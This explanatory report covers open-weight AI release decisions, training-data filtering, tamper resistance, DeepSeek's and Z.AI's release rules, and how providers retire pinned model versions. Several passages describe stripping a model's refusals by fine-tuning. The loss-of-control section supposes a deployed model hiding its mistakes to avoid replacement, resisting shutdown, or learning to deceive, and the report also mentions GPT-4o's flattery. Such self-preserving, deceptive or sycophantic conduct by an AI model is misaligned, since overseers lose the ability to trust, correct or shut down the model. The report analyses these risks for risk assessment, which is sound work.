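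Guessing is a serious problem in this kind of test. On the public set of four-option questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues had to remove questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Otherwise, a model with none of the tested knowledge could have scored fairly well, making a good filter look ineffective.

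### Why filtering did less for gpt-oss

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material, especially about biosecurity, out of the training data for gpt-oss, using filters from an earlier model. This cut several collections of biology text roughly in half. To test whether the filtering had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been filtered in the same way. They trained both models to stop refusing. If the filtering had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology than its general ability would predict, but it did about as well as expected.

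Halving a collection is very different from removing everything on a subject, because a fact that appears in a hundred documents will still appear in about fifty, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini is also indirect, since other differences between the models may have made up for the missing text. So the two studies don't really contradict each other. O'Brien and colleagues showed that thorough removal can work in a fairly small model, while Wallace and colleagues found that a partial cut made no visible difference in a much larger one.

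Nobody has yet shown publicly how well thorough removal of training data works in the most capable models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the unfiltered one got half the public biology questions right, and did not try to match the best models of that size. Casper and colleagues note that larger models may learn more from each document, so they might need stricter filters. They also complain that developers often don't report how much data they removed, which makes comparison difficult.

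According to Casper and colleagues, the evidence so far suggests that filtering training data has the most lasting effect when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does less to control tendencies, such as writing abusive messages, or knowledge of a narrow topic. Knowledge of hacking would be particularly hard to filter out, because people who defend computer systems need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

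### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers try to make a finished model resist modification, rather than changing its training data. They often report that in their own tests the model can withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when outside researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Methods that survive repeated attacks usually damage the model's general knowledge or its ability to write fluently. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes critics making both of these complaints.

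Defenders usually train a model against only a few kinds of attack, and an outsider can choose a different one. An assessor who sees a claim of tamper resistance should therefore check who tried to break the defence. If the same people designed it, the claim needs an independent test. The test report should state the cost of the attack as well as the number of steps, because even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

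The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called technical protections for open-weight models "immature" in November 2025. A year later, the Framework still lists tamper resistance among the central unsolved problems. It describes newer ideas, such as training certain abilities into a separate part of the model and leaving that part out of the published weights. So far, researchers have shown this to work only in small models.

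For now, an assessor should assume that a determined person with the weights can remove an open-weight model's refusals. Knowledge left out of the training data is harder to add, but a user can supply some of it in the prompt. Neither refusals nor data filtering will do much for the dental practice, whose model could hurt a patient by getting the instructions for an antibiotic wrong. Filtering medicine out of the training data would make that mistake more likely. The practice needs somebody who knows the right dose to read the letters before they go out.

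## Deciding whether to publish the weights

A developer can host a model now and publish its weights later, but it can't take the weights back once they are published. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls this asymmetry one of the defining features of managing open-weight risk.

In the earlier invented example, a model's ordinary errors cost $0.28 million if a correction reached every copy after 30 days, and $2.6 million if no correction ever came. A developer that publishes the weights accepts a cost close to the second figure. Publishing may still be worthwhile, since people gain a lot from having the weights. But the developer can also host the model for a while before deciding whether to publish them.

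### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the value of this third choice in 1974. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. Nobody can restore the wilderness if people later decide they would rather have it. Arrow and Fisher showed that decision-makers should reduce the expected benefit of development to account for this lost choice, even if they don't mind taking risks. In the same year, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives "option value".

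Suppose publishing a sound model brings 40 units of benefit, publishing one with a serious fault does 95 units of harm, and publishing nothing brings zero. The developer thinks there is a 5% chance of a serious fault. The expected value of publishing now is 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 95, or about 33 units, so publishing now looks clearly better than never publishing.

The developer could instead offer a three-month hosted preview. The delay costs 3 units of benefit, and to begin with we can assume that the preview will certainly expose a serious fault if there is one. The developer would then keep the weights back. The expected value of waiting is 0.95 × 40 − 3, or 35 units, so the preview is worth having. In general, waiting pays when

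**chance that the preview exposes a serious fault × 95 > 3**

which means a chance above about 3.2%. The 40 units don't appear in this condition, because the developer publishes a sound model in either case. A developer can therefore be right that its model will do far more good than harm and still be wrong to publish it today.

The delay does little harm in this example because most people can use the hosted version in the meantime. It would do more harm if most users were like the insurer's fraud team, whose medical records can't leave the building.

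Real previews miss some faults, and the less they catch, the more likely a fault has to be before waiting makes sense.

| Share of serious faults the preview would expose | Chance of a serious fault above which waiting pays |
|---|---|
| All | 3.2% |
| Half | 6.3% |
| One in five | 15.8% |
| One in thirty | 94.7% |

A preview that would catch fewer than about one serious fault in 32 is never worth 3 units, however worried the developer is.

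Repeating a preview soon stops being worthwhile too. If the developer starts with a 10% chance of a fault and the preview catches half of all faults, the first preview saves an expected 4.75 units. If that preview finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 5.3%. A second preview that caught half of the remaining faults would save only 2.5 units, less than its cost, and it would probably do worse because the first preview would already have caught the easy faults. So the developer should publish, unless it has thought of a better test.

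The calculation also assumes that the developer will act on what it learns. A developer that has already announced a release date and promised the weights to customers may find reasons to call almost any fault minor. Before the preview begins, an assessor should ask the developer to state in writing which findings would stop publication.

Even a developer with good intentions may weigh the harm against the delay differently from everyone else, because most of the 95 units of harm would fall on other people. If the developer would suffer only a tenth of the harm but all of the losses from delay, it would benefit from waiting only when the chance of exposing a fault was above 32%. This is one reason for developers to adopt a written rule before they have a particular model to sell. Two such rules appeared in China at the end of 2026.

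### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a summary of its policy on systemic risk, meaning society-wide harm. The Chinese news article *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that the company describes the policy as an internal framework. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

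DeepSeek assesses the hosted service and the weights separately. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that permission to offer a model on the company's website or to other programs doesn't extend to the weights. The most detailed account, 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), adds that every model intended for publication must be tested in all four areas without its service guardrails.

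The rest of the rule depends on how the model compares with others. DeepSeek compares models separately in each risk area, so a model with modest overall scores can reach the highest level in one area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The conditions in the table are based on that summary, 刘 and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

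| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the best models in the world | DeepSeek analyses the model against its red lines, applies strict mitigations, considers a staged release, and gets its ethics committee's approval |
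| L3 | At or above the best models in the world | As well as getting the committee's approval, DeepSeek shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and documents it internally |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. 刘 reports that the members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee invites outside experts when it needs them.

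If DeepSeek can't show the margin at L3, it may delay the release, substitute another version or restrict some of the model's abilities, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news article, reports that the Chinese developers Alibaba and Tencent have already released advanced models with reduced ability to help with cyberattacks. An assessor would want to know whether such a reduction survives further training.

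The rule leaves a lot to the company's discretion. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is only beginning. People at DeepSeek decide how large a margin is "sufficient", and the company has a stake in the answer. Because the documentation is internal, outsiders may learn that a margin exists without learning its size. L2 requires DeepSeek only to consider a staged release, so the company can decide against one.

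L1 has a different weakness, because it compares the model only with what others have published. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of dangerous ability, and DeepSeek has a model that scores 62. That model is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a competitor then publishes a model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model becomes L1, although nothing about it has changed. It may now be less harmful to publish, since people can already get something more capable. But if 62 was above the level society could safely handle, the competitor's release doesn't make it safe.

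It is also hard to predict how the company's interests will affect its decisions. 刘 doubts that developers will always keep voluntary promises when safety and profit conflict. Breaking such a promise usually means publishing too much. But Inc. Russia points out that if DeepSeek kept its strongest models closed, business customers might come to depend more on its cloud service. DeepSeek could then have a commercial reason to find the margin insufficient and still sell access to the same model. A published record of each decision would help outsiders judge both suspicions.

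Even so, the policy goes further than what most developers have been doing. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in the Bulgarian article, looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, about 31 models. DeepSeek hasn't yet closed any model under the new rule, so nobody outside the company has seen how the rule works in practice.

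### Green, yellow and red zones

The other rule is the framework that the developer Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published in November 2026. It sorts models into three zones by the risk that remains after the developer has done what it can to reduce it.

A model is in the green zone if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both from the model and from what others might make from it, including versions with the safeguards removed. The developer may publish the weights with documentation, and should then monitor whatever channels it has for reports of harm.

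In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the websites that distribute models take additional measures. The developer should not publish the weights immediately. It could instead give access to vetted researchers and auditors, approve individual users for particular purposes, or host the model while it continues to evaluate the weights. In the red zone, where the model has crossed a red line in some area of risk, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

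Yellow is fairly comfortable for a hosted model because the provider can check who its customers are, filter what they send and cut them off. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that these measures stop working once the weights are public. It therefore recommends that open-weight models count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than hosted ones. It also notes that a release makes the model available to everyone from ordinary users to well-funded teams, and the developer can't choose among them.

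The framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be, but an invented example shows how a developer might calculate it. Suppose a hosted provider's guardrails stop 95% of harmful attempts, and published weights stop none. The same capability then does 20 times as much harm in the published model. If expected harm doubles with every five points on a test of dangerous ability, that difference corresponds to about 22 points. A developer that allows a hosted model to score 70 should therefore publish the weights only if the model scores below 48. Each of these numbers would be hard to establish, but if a developer wrote down its guesses, other people could at least dispute them.

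Under the framework, the threshold depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three outpace society's ability to cope. So the same weights might be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable next year, perhaps because hospitals have improved their security or companies that make DNA to order have started screening requests. This is another reason to wait, since a delay can reduce the harm even if the preview finds nothing wrong.

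But the framework leaves developers to weigh these factors by "holistic judgment", and it accepts that they will reach different conclusions about the same model. It also suggests that open-weight developers could raise their thresholds over time, as outsiders help find and fix problems. A developer eager to publish could use that suggestion to raise its thresholds further than is justified.

Because of these judgements, the two rules can disagree. For example, a model might be slightly weaker than the best open-weight model at designing cyberattacks, when both are good enough to shut down a hospital network. DeepSeek's rule would put it in L1 for cyberattacks, which doesn't itself require a red-line analysis. The framework would put it in the red zone if that ability crossed a red line. A developer could apply both rules and follow the stricter answer, so that models in L1 would also be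 checked against the red lines.

### What a preview can find

Both rules recommend staged release, in which the developer gives access in steps and publishes the weights last, if at all. The framework cites Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.AI said people could use the model for harm as well as good, so it first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access, including through its hosted service, and published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations and preparations.

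This order seems sensible. But Z.AI helped write the framework, which describes the steps without reporting what the partners found or whether Z.AI changed the weights as a result. The partners may have noticed that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks and considered this acceptable, or they may have missed it. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the next staged release, and a short public summary would have shown which happened.

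The French company Mistral set out a similar order for Mistral Large 4: a hosted preview on 6 October 2026, three more weeks of training, and then the release of the weights. If the model needs those three weeks anyway, the preview doesn't delay the release, so any chance of finding a serious fault makes it worthwhile. The developer can also use what it learns to change the weights before releasing them.

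The same training also makes the published model slightly different from the one people tried in the preview, and it can introduce faults as well as remove them. GPT-4o's flattery came from an update of this kind. The published model could be faulty even if the previewed one behaved perfectly for every customer. The developer therefore has to repeat its tests on the final weights, and an assessor should ask for the date of the tests as well as the results.

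A developer can also correct a fault during the preview without changing the weights, by adding something like the classifier that Anthropic built for Claude Fable 5. That was enough for Fable 5 because Anthropic wasn't going to publish the weights. If a developer corrected a fault this way and then published the weights, everyone who downloaded them would get the fault without the classifier. For each problem the preview exposed, the assessor should ask whether the correction is in the weights or in the service around them.

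Whether a preview is worthwhile also depends on the kind of fault. Suppose the invented model from the earlier calculations has a three-month preview in which it makes 10 million decisions a day, a tenth of what its published weights would make at first. Over the whole preview, it would make 900 million decisions. An ordinary error that happens once in a million decisions would occur about 900 times, so the developer would have a good chance of hearing about it. A disaster that happens once in 100 billion decisions would have less than a 1% chance of occurring. By the calculation in the table, waiting for such a disaster to happen would never justify the preview, and the developer would need experts to search for it deliberately.

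A hosted preview can expose poor answers and prompts that get past the refusals, but it shows little about what a skilled team could make from the weights, because customers can't retrain the model or examine its internals. To test that, some trusted outsiders would need the weights themselves, under an agreement to keep them secure. Each additional copy makes a leak more likely. If 50 research groups each have a one in 1,000 chance of losing control of their copy, the chance that at least one of them does is about 5%, and a single leak would take away the developer's choice about whether to publish. Letting researchers examine the weights on the developer's own machines would avoid most of this risk.

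### The argument over open weights

People who accept this arithmetic may still disagree about publication because they weigh the benefits and harms differently. An industry letter of July 2026 defended open weights on the grounds that they allow outside scrutiny, help with defence against attackers, and reduce dependence on a few providers. In his reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that nobody can undo a release.

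Scrutiny is a strong argument for publishing the weights. Researchers who have them can check a developer's claims, study the inside of the model, and attack it with the same tools a criminal would use. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning depends on useful information arriving while the decision-maker waits. If outsiders could discover a fault only by having the weights, the developer would learn nothing by waiting, and the option value would disappear. But information that arrives after publication comes too late for the copies people already have, and mostly helps with the next model. A developer can get much of the same scrutiny before publication by giving researchers access on its own machines, although it would then choose the researchers and might leave out its harshest critics.

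Defence is harder to judge. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework notes that a hospital's security staff, for instance, can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own systems, so they can respond to an attack without waiting for a provider. Attackers get the model on the same day. The framework says the net effect depends on whether defences spread faster than attacks improve. The Firefox example shows why defenders often struggle to keep up, since they have to get millions of people to install an update while an attacker needs to succeed on only one machine. Another use for a staged release is to give defenders the model some months before everyone else, which would improve their chances.

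Nobody can recall a company's copy of an open-weight model. Customers value this independence, but it also worries Amodei. The companies that relied on Claude Fable 5 lost access to the model in a single evening, whereas a company with its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept working. A hosted preview cannot provide this benefit, however long it lasts.

But independence doesn't always require the most powerful model. The insurer's fraud team needs a model that can read medical records on its own workstation, and last year's model may do that well. If the greatest dangers come only from the newest models, a developer could offer its strongest model only as a hosted service for a year while publishing the weights of the previous one. The fraud team would lose little, but the delay would be harder on a hospital defending itself against an attacker who has access to a newer model.

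Other participants disagree about what a new release should be compared with. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. They proposed identifying a specific threat, assessing the existing risk and defences, and then looking for evidence that open models made the threat worse. They applied this approach to earlier studies of misuse and found the research too incomplete to establish how much risk open models added. Concordia AI and Z.AI accept the idea in their framework but say that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

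Measuring how much danger a release adds is useful. If a model can explain how to culture a bacterium, but so can any university library, withholding the weights protects nobody. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that at least seven Chinese developers now publish the weights of systems with formidable abilities. It judges these systems by their total risk to the United States, however far they trail the best American models. A developer needs to measure both the added and the total danger, because a release that adds little can still take the total too high.

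### Does publication make loss of control more likely?

The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework omits loss of control from its list of risks because it finds "no substantial evidence" that open release makes this risk worse than hosted release does. DeepSeek includes loss of control among its four risks and tests models for it before publishing them. The difference matters because loss of control could happen on a very large scale, and a fault that caused it would be among the worst to leave uncorrected.

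The two positions are closer than they look, because DeepSeek considers whether a model poses the risk at all, while the framework is about whether publishing the weights adds to it. A model that resisted being shut down would be dangerous on its developer's own servers too. The framework takes its red lines from an earlier framework that does cover loss of control, so a model that crossed that line would presumably still fall in the red zone.

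But the absence of evidence doesn't prove much here. The same framework says that developers can't see how people use published weights. Suppose a copy of a model running a company's computer systems started hiding its mistakes to avoid being replaced. Its developer would have no way to detect this, and the company might never notice. Few reports of such incidents would reach researchers, whether or not publication made the incidents more common. The framework says the risk will be added if evidence appears. That is reasonable for a document, which can be revised, but it would do nothing about weights already published.

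Publication could also plausibly make things worse. As 刘 explains, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. This distinction makes sense for a hosted model, because the developer decides on any further training. It is much less reassuring for published weights, because someone else could train a model that is already able to deceive people and make it tend to do so, perhaps without meaning to. If a hosted model starts to deceive people, its host can stop serving it within hours, whereas each operator of a published model would have to notice the problem and act.

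On the other hand, outside researchers could study a published model for signs of deception, and a very large model needs expensive hardware, which limits where it could run unnoticed. Nobody knows how these effects balance. DeepSeek's approach seems the better one for now, because testing for loss of control before publication requires fairly few resources and the developer can't fix a problem afterwards.

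### "Someone else will release it"

A developer may accept that publishing the weights is risky and still argue that withholding them would achieve nothing, because a competitor will soon publish something just as good. Some evidence supports this prediction. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that people have expected the Chinese government to force its developers to become more closed since January 2025, but open releases have continued. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called on people to encourage open source.

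Suppose there is an 80% chance that a competitor will publish an equally capable model within a few weeks. The developer's own release would then add only about a fifth as much harm, and about a fifth as much benefit, as it otherwise would, since most users would soon have had the competitor's model anyway. Because both shrink by the same proportion, a release that would have done more harm than good still would.

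If the prediction is right, people also lose little by waiting, because they can download a competitor's model while the developer finishes its preview. In the first example, if the harm from the delay fell by 80%, from 3 units to 0.6, the preview would be worthwhile whenever the chance of exposing a serious fault was above about 0.6%. This assumes that the fault is specific to the developer's own model, as many faults are. If that model has learned the wrong dose of an antibiotic, the dental practice won't get the same mistake by downloading a competitor's model. The argument that someone else will release a similar model anyway applies best to dangerous knowledge and skills, which several developers' models may acquire at about the same time.

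The argument that someone else will publish anyway becomes less convincing when every developer uses it. If five developers have similar models that none of them should publish, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic developer decides for all of them. If developers also reason that somebody will publish eventually, the chance rises further, and they help make their own prediction true. Public rules like DeepSeek's can reduce this pressure, since a developer that sees its competitors holding back has less reason to assume they will publish.

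Small risks also add up over many releases. Suppose each new model adds half a percentage point to the chance of some catastrophe. A developer might reasonably call that negligible, and a rule that allowed up to 1% per release would approve every model. But if the added risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe after 40 releases is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. To keep the total below 5%, each release could add no more than about 0.13%. Forty releases is modest for an industry in which nine companies have produced 857 models, although most of those would add far less risk than a new leading model.

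The framework recommends that developers periodically review whether the overall trend has changed the threshold for release. Developers can easily put this off because no single one is responsible for the total. A simple precaution would be to compare each new model with both the best model available today and the best one available on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026. The second comparison would show a gradual rise that the first would miss, and somebody would have to explain why that rise is acceptable.

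Most people who decide whether to publish weights will face smaller questions than this. Suppose the insurer's telephone supplier wants to publish the model it trained on recorded calls. The model is nowhere near the frontier, so DeepSeek's rule would put it in L1, and the framework doesn't cover such models. But language models sometimes repeat parts of their training data word for word, and this one might reveal a caller's bank details to a stranger. No competitor is going to publish those recordings. The supplier could spend two weeks trying to extract account numbers from the model, at very little cost. If it found even one, it could retrain the model without the recordings before anyone else had a copy.

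## Setting an end date for a pinned version

Unlike published weights, a pinned version always has an end date, because the provider eventually wants the machines it runs on for newer models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company retires old versions to free this capacity. A date chosen for that reason has little to do with how much harm the version is doing, so the customer should set its own end date before people get used to the model.

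### Why customers pin

The insurer pinned its sorter because its engineers had spent a month testing one snapshot. An automatic update would have replaced that snapshot with a model they hadn't tested.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of the model's programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person could easily have deleted the marks, but software that ran the code automatically would have failed. Updates could also help, since GPT-3.5 got better at the prime-number task over the same months.

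Customers could keep either version of GPT-4 for about three years. OpenAI set end dates of 26 March 2026 for the March snapshot and 23 October 2026 for the June one.

Newer models can bring similar changes. According to baeke.info (2026), which summarises Microsoft's migration advice, a replacement may write longer and more cautious summaries, leave fields out of structured data, or use its tools in a different order. These changes don't cause crashes, so users notice them before any monitoring system detects them. This warning doesn't show how often such changes happen.

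Some migrations are certain to break a program. Programmers often set a number called the temperature to zero to make a model's answers less random. According to Anthropic, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any temperature except the default. A program that sets the temperature to zero would therefore work with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but get an error from Sonnet 5.5, the recommended replacement.

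In regulated work, a new model may also require repeating formal checks. A company that sells software for reading X-rays might have to show again that the software reads them accurately, which could take longer than the provider's notice period. Researchers pin versions so that other people can repeat their experiments, but once the provider retires the snapshot, nobody outside the provider can repeat them.

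### How long providers keep a version

The table gives the rules in the providers' own documentation, as of November 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic and mid-2026 for Google (*Gemini deprecations*) and Microsoft. Amazon has two sets of rules for Bedrock, its service for running many developers' models. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers models launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026, and *Model lifecycle* covers later ones.

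| Provider | Minimum life | Notice before retirement | Ways to stay longer | Requests after the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None stated | Six months; three for specialised variants and image models; as little as two weeks for previews | Dedicated capacity, in some cases | Fail |
| Anthropic | An earliest retirement date for each active version, often a year after release | 60 days | None stated | Fail |
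| Google (Gemini API) | An earliest shutdown date for some versions | "Advance notice" of no fixed length | None stated | Fail |
| Microsoft Azure | 18 months, or less for some models | 60 days; 30 for previews | None | Fail, unless Azure has moved the customer to a newer model |
| Amazon Bedrock, older launches | 12 months | Six months, the last three or more possibly at a higher price | Private arrangement with the developer | Fail |
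| Amazon Bedrock, newer launches | A date on the model's information card, where there is one | Six months or 45 days | Private arrangement with the developer | Fail |

Customers sometimes get less notice than these rules suggest. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its last two dated GPT-4o snapshots would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, and the snapshots appear to be ordinary, generally available models, which should get six. At least one user complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI can give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but its list of shutdowns gives no such reason for GPT-4o. On Bedrock, Claude 3.5 Sonnet entered its final period in Mumbai, Singapore and Seoul on 10 October 2026 and had an end date of 13 November, 34 days later, though customers there may have had some earlier warning.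 An assessor therefore shouldn't treat a published minimum notice period as a guarantee.

Sellers can also postpone a retirement date. OpenAI first planned to retire a speech model, gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, on 23 July 2026, but by November had moved the date to 6 January 2027. Two sellers of the same snapshot may also retire it at different times. The Azure schedule that Microsoft published in June kept gpt-5-2025-08-07 available 57 days longer than OpenAI does, but retired gpt-4o-2024-11-20 three and a half months sooner. It also gave GPT-5.5 12 months instead of the standard 18. An assessor therefore has to look up the retirement date for the exact version and seller.

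What happens after the end date also matters. If requests fail, the insurer's letters pile up and somebody notices within the hour. Azure can instead automatically move customers who share capacity with others to a newer model. When two GPT-4o snapshots retired on 31 March 2026, it moved these customers to GPT-5.1. Their software kept working, but with a model they might never have tested. Customers can turn this off, so that the old deployment stops working at retirement. That is probably safer for the insurer, since clerks can sort the letters by hand for a day. A service that answers emergency calls might reasonably prefer an untested model to having no model.

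AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud all stop new customers from adopting a version some time before they retire it, so a version with a known fault doesn't gain new customers in its final months. But on AWS's Bedrock, an existing customer may also lose access to a retiring model after 15 days without using it, so a researcher who repeats an experiment once a month could lose the model well before its end date.

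### A fault found on release day

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how long a fault could stay in service under these rules. Its snapshot is dated 29 September 2025. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave notice that it would retire the snapshot on 30 November. If somebody had found a fault on the snapshot date and Anthropic had corrected it only in later models, a customer who stayed to the end would have used the faulty version for 427 days. On Bedrock, where the end date is 8 April 2027, the period would be 556 days.

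At the insurer's 2,000 letters a working day, the snapshot would handle about 585,000 letters through Anthropic or 762,000 through Bedrock. If the fault misdirected one letter in a thousand and each error cost $5, the extra months on Bedrock would add less than $900. Those months would matter much more if the same snapshot controlled a hospital's medicine orders.

A fine-tuned model can outlast the snapshot it was trained from. OpenAI shuts down customers' fine-tuned models together with the originals. But in its June schedule, Microsoft planned to keep fine-tuned versions of gpt-4o-2024-08-06 running on Azure until 1 October 2027, a year after the original's retirement and more than three years after the date in the snapshot's name. If a fault in GPT-4o survived fine-tuning, it could remain in use until then.

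### GPT-4o and GPT-5.5

A company may remove a model from one product while keeping it available in another. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. The Decoder reports that users objected strongly and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Some people had become attached to it, and it had a reputation for people-pleasing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

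On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had brought the model back because some users needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since made the tone of newer models easier to adjust, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand, because non-paying users couldn't choose the model. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is a large number, and subscribers again complained on social media.

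Until 3 April, businesses, universities and schools could use GPT-4o in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular task. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, people could continue their existing conversations, but newer models wrote the replies.

Developers kept GPT-4o for much longer than ChatGPT users did. On 17 February 2026, after three months' notice, OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, one of the versions available through its API (the connection through which other companies' software uses a model). VentureBeat's November 2025 headline, *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, concerned only that version but could easily have suggested that all API access was ending. The earliest dated snapshot had an end date of 23 October 2026, and the other two will run until 14 January 2027, eleven months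 after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. During those months, anyone with a developer account could still use the model, as could customers of any app built on it. An assessor who reads that a company has "retired" a model should ask which products no longer offer it.

OpenAI planned the same separation for GPT-5.5. It planned to remove the model from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, on 14 October 2026 but keep it available to developers. By 18 November, OpenAI had set no end date for GPT-5.5 in the API. It had scheduled only a specialised variant, gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, for retirement, on 1 February 2027. The insurer could therefore still have pinned GPT-5.5 after its planned removal from ChatGPT.

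### Correcting what surrounds the snapshot

While a version is running, its customer can correct a lot without changing the weights. In its second year, the insurer's sorter misdirected a fifth of the letters from customers' AI assistants, and some of its mistakes led to cancelled policies, which brought the annual harm to about $137,000.

The easiest remedy is to limit the model's tools. If a clerk had to confirm every cancellation and caught all the wrongful ones, the sorter would make as many mistakes as before, but the average cost of an error would fall from $25 back to $5, and the annual harm to about $27,000.

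The insurer could then add a filter that sends every letter over two pages to a clerk. If this caught four-fifths of the letters written by AI assistants, errors would fall from about 5,500 a year to 1,500, and the harm would fall to about $7,400. Clerks would have to read at least 20,000 more letters a year, which would cost at least $10,000 at 50 cents each. The filter would therefore pay for itself as long as customers don't write too many long letters themselves.

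It could also change the system instructions, perhaps by telling the model to read to the end before choosing a department. This was OpenAI's first response when GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025. New instructions apply to every letter, so they may cause new mistakes. The engineers should test them as they would test a new version.

None of this makes the model more accurate on inputs that the filter lets through. About 5,000 of the letters from AI assistants would be short enough to pass, and the sorter would still misdirect a fifth of them. A filter that caught exactly the letters the sorter misdirects would have to classify letters more accurately than the sorter does. The insurer would then be running a second model to correct the first, and might as well use the second model to do the sorting.

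The provider can also change the filters and instructions around the model, and a customer may find it hard to tell what has changed. In January 2026 a subscriber quoted by Nairametrics complained that GPT-4o had started flagging harmless conversations about Airbnb, while o3 and GPT-4.1 did not. He concluded that OpenAI had restricted GPT-4o. He may have been right, but one person's experience can't show whether the filters, the instructions or the weights were responsible.

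### What to arrange when adopting a version

The end date should go in the same document that approves the deployment. The customer can choose it by counting back from the earliest date on which the provider might retire the version. Suppose the insurer needs two weeks to adapt its instructions to a new model, four weeks to run the old and new models together, and four more weeks to use the new model while the old one is still available as a fallback. That is 70 days, but Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice, so the insurer would have to skip part of the work if it waited for the notice. For a version that Anthropic has committed not to retire before 22 September 2027, the insurer should start by 14 July.

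The insurer may not know in July which model it will move to. Microsoft names an official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because an earlier choice might no longer be the best available. OpenAI's recommendations also change quickly. It suggested replacing the first GPT-4o snapshot with GPT-5.5 and, six months later, replacing the other snapshots with gpt-6-luna. So the insurer should set the date at adoption and choose the replacement when the work begins, preferring a version that is far from retirement.

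From the first day, the insurer should keep a test set of real letters, each labelled with the right department, and add every serious mistake the clerks find. It should store this set in its own files, because OpenAI's Evals dashboard for building and running such tests shuts down on 30 November 2026. The insurer should also save the old version's answers, because it won't be able to reproduce them after the version is retired.

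The test set may miss new kinds of letter, so the next step is to send live letters to both versions while acting only on the old one's decisions. Each version would sort 40,000 letters in four weeks. If the old one gets 1.1% wrong and the new one 0.2%, they would disagree on about 500 letters at most, which a clerk could read in a few days. She should also read a random sample of the letters they agree on, since both may be making the same mistake.

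Azure customers with reserved capacity can set up the new model alongside the old one, test it, and then switch. Azure also offers them a faster method that moves their traffic to the new model within 20 to 30 minutes, without interruption, but a customer who uses it without testing first will learn about the new model's faults from its own users. Google Cloud advises customers who have run out of time to point their software to the recommended model, test the most critical features, and deploy.

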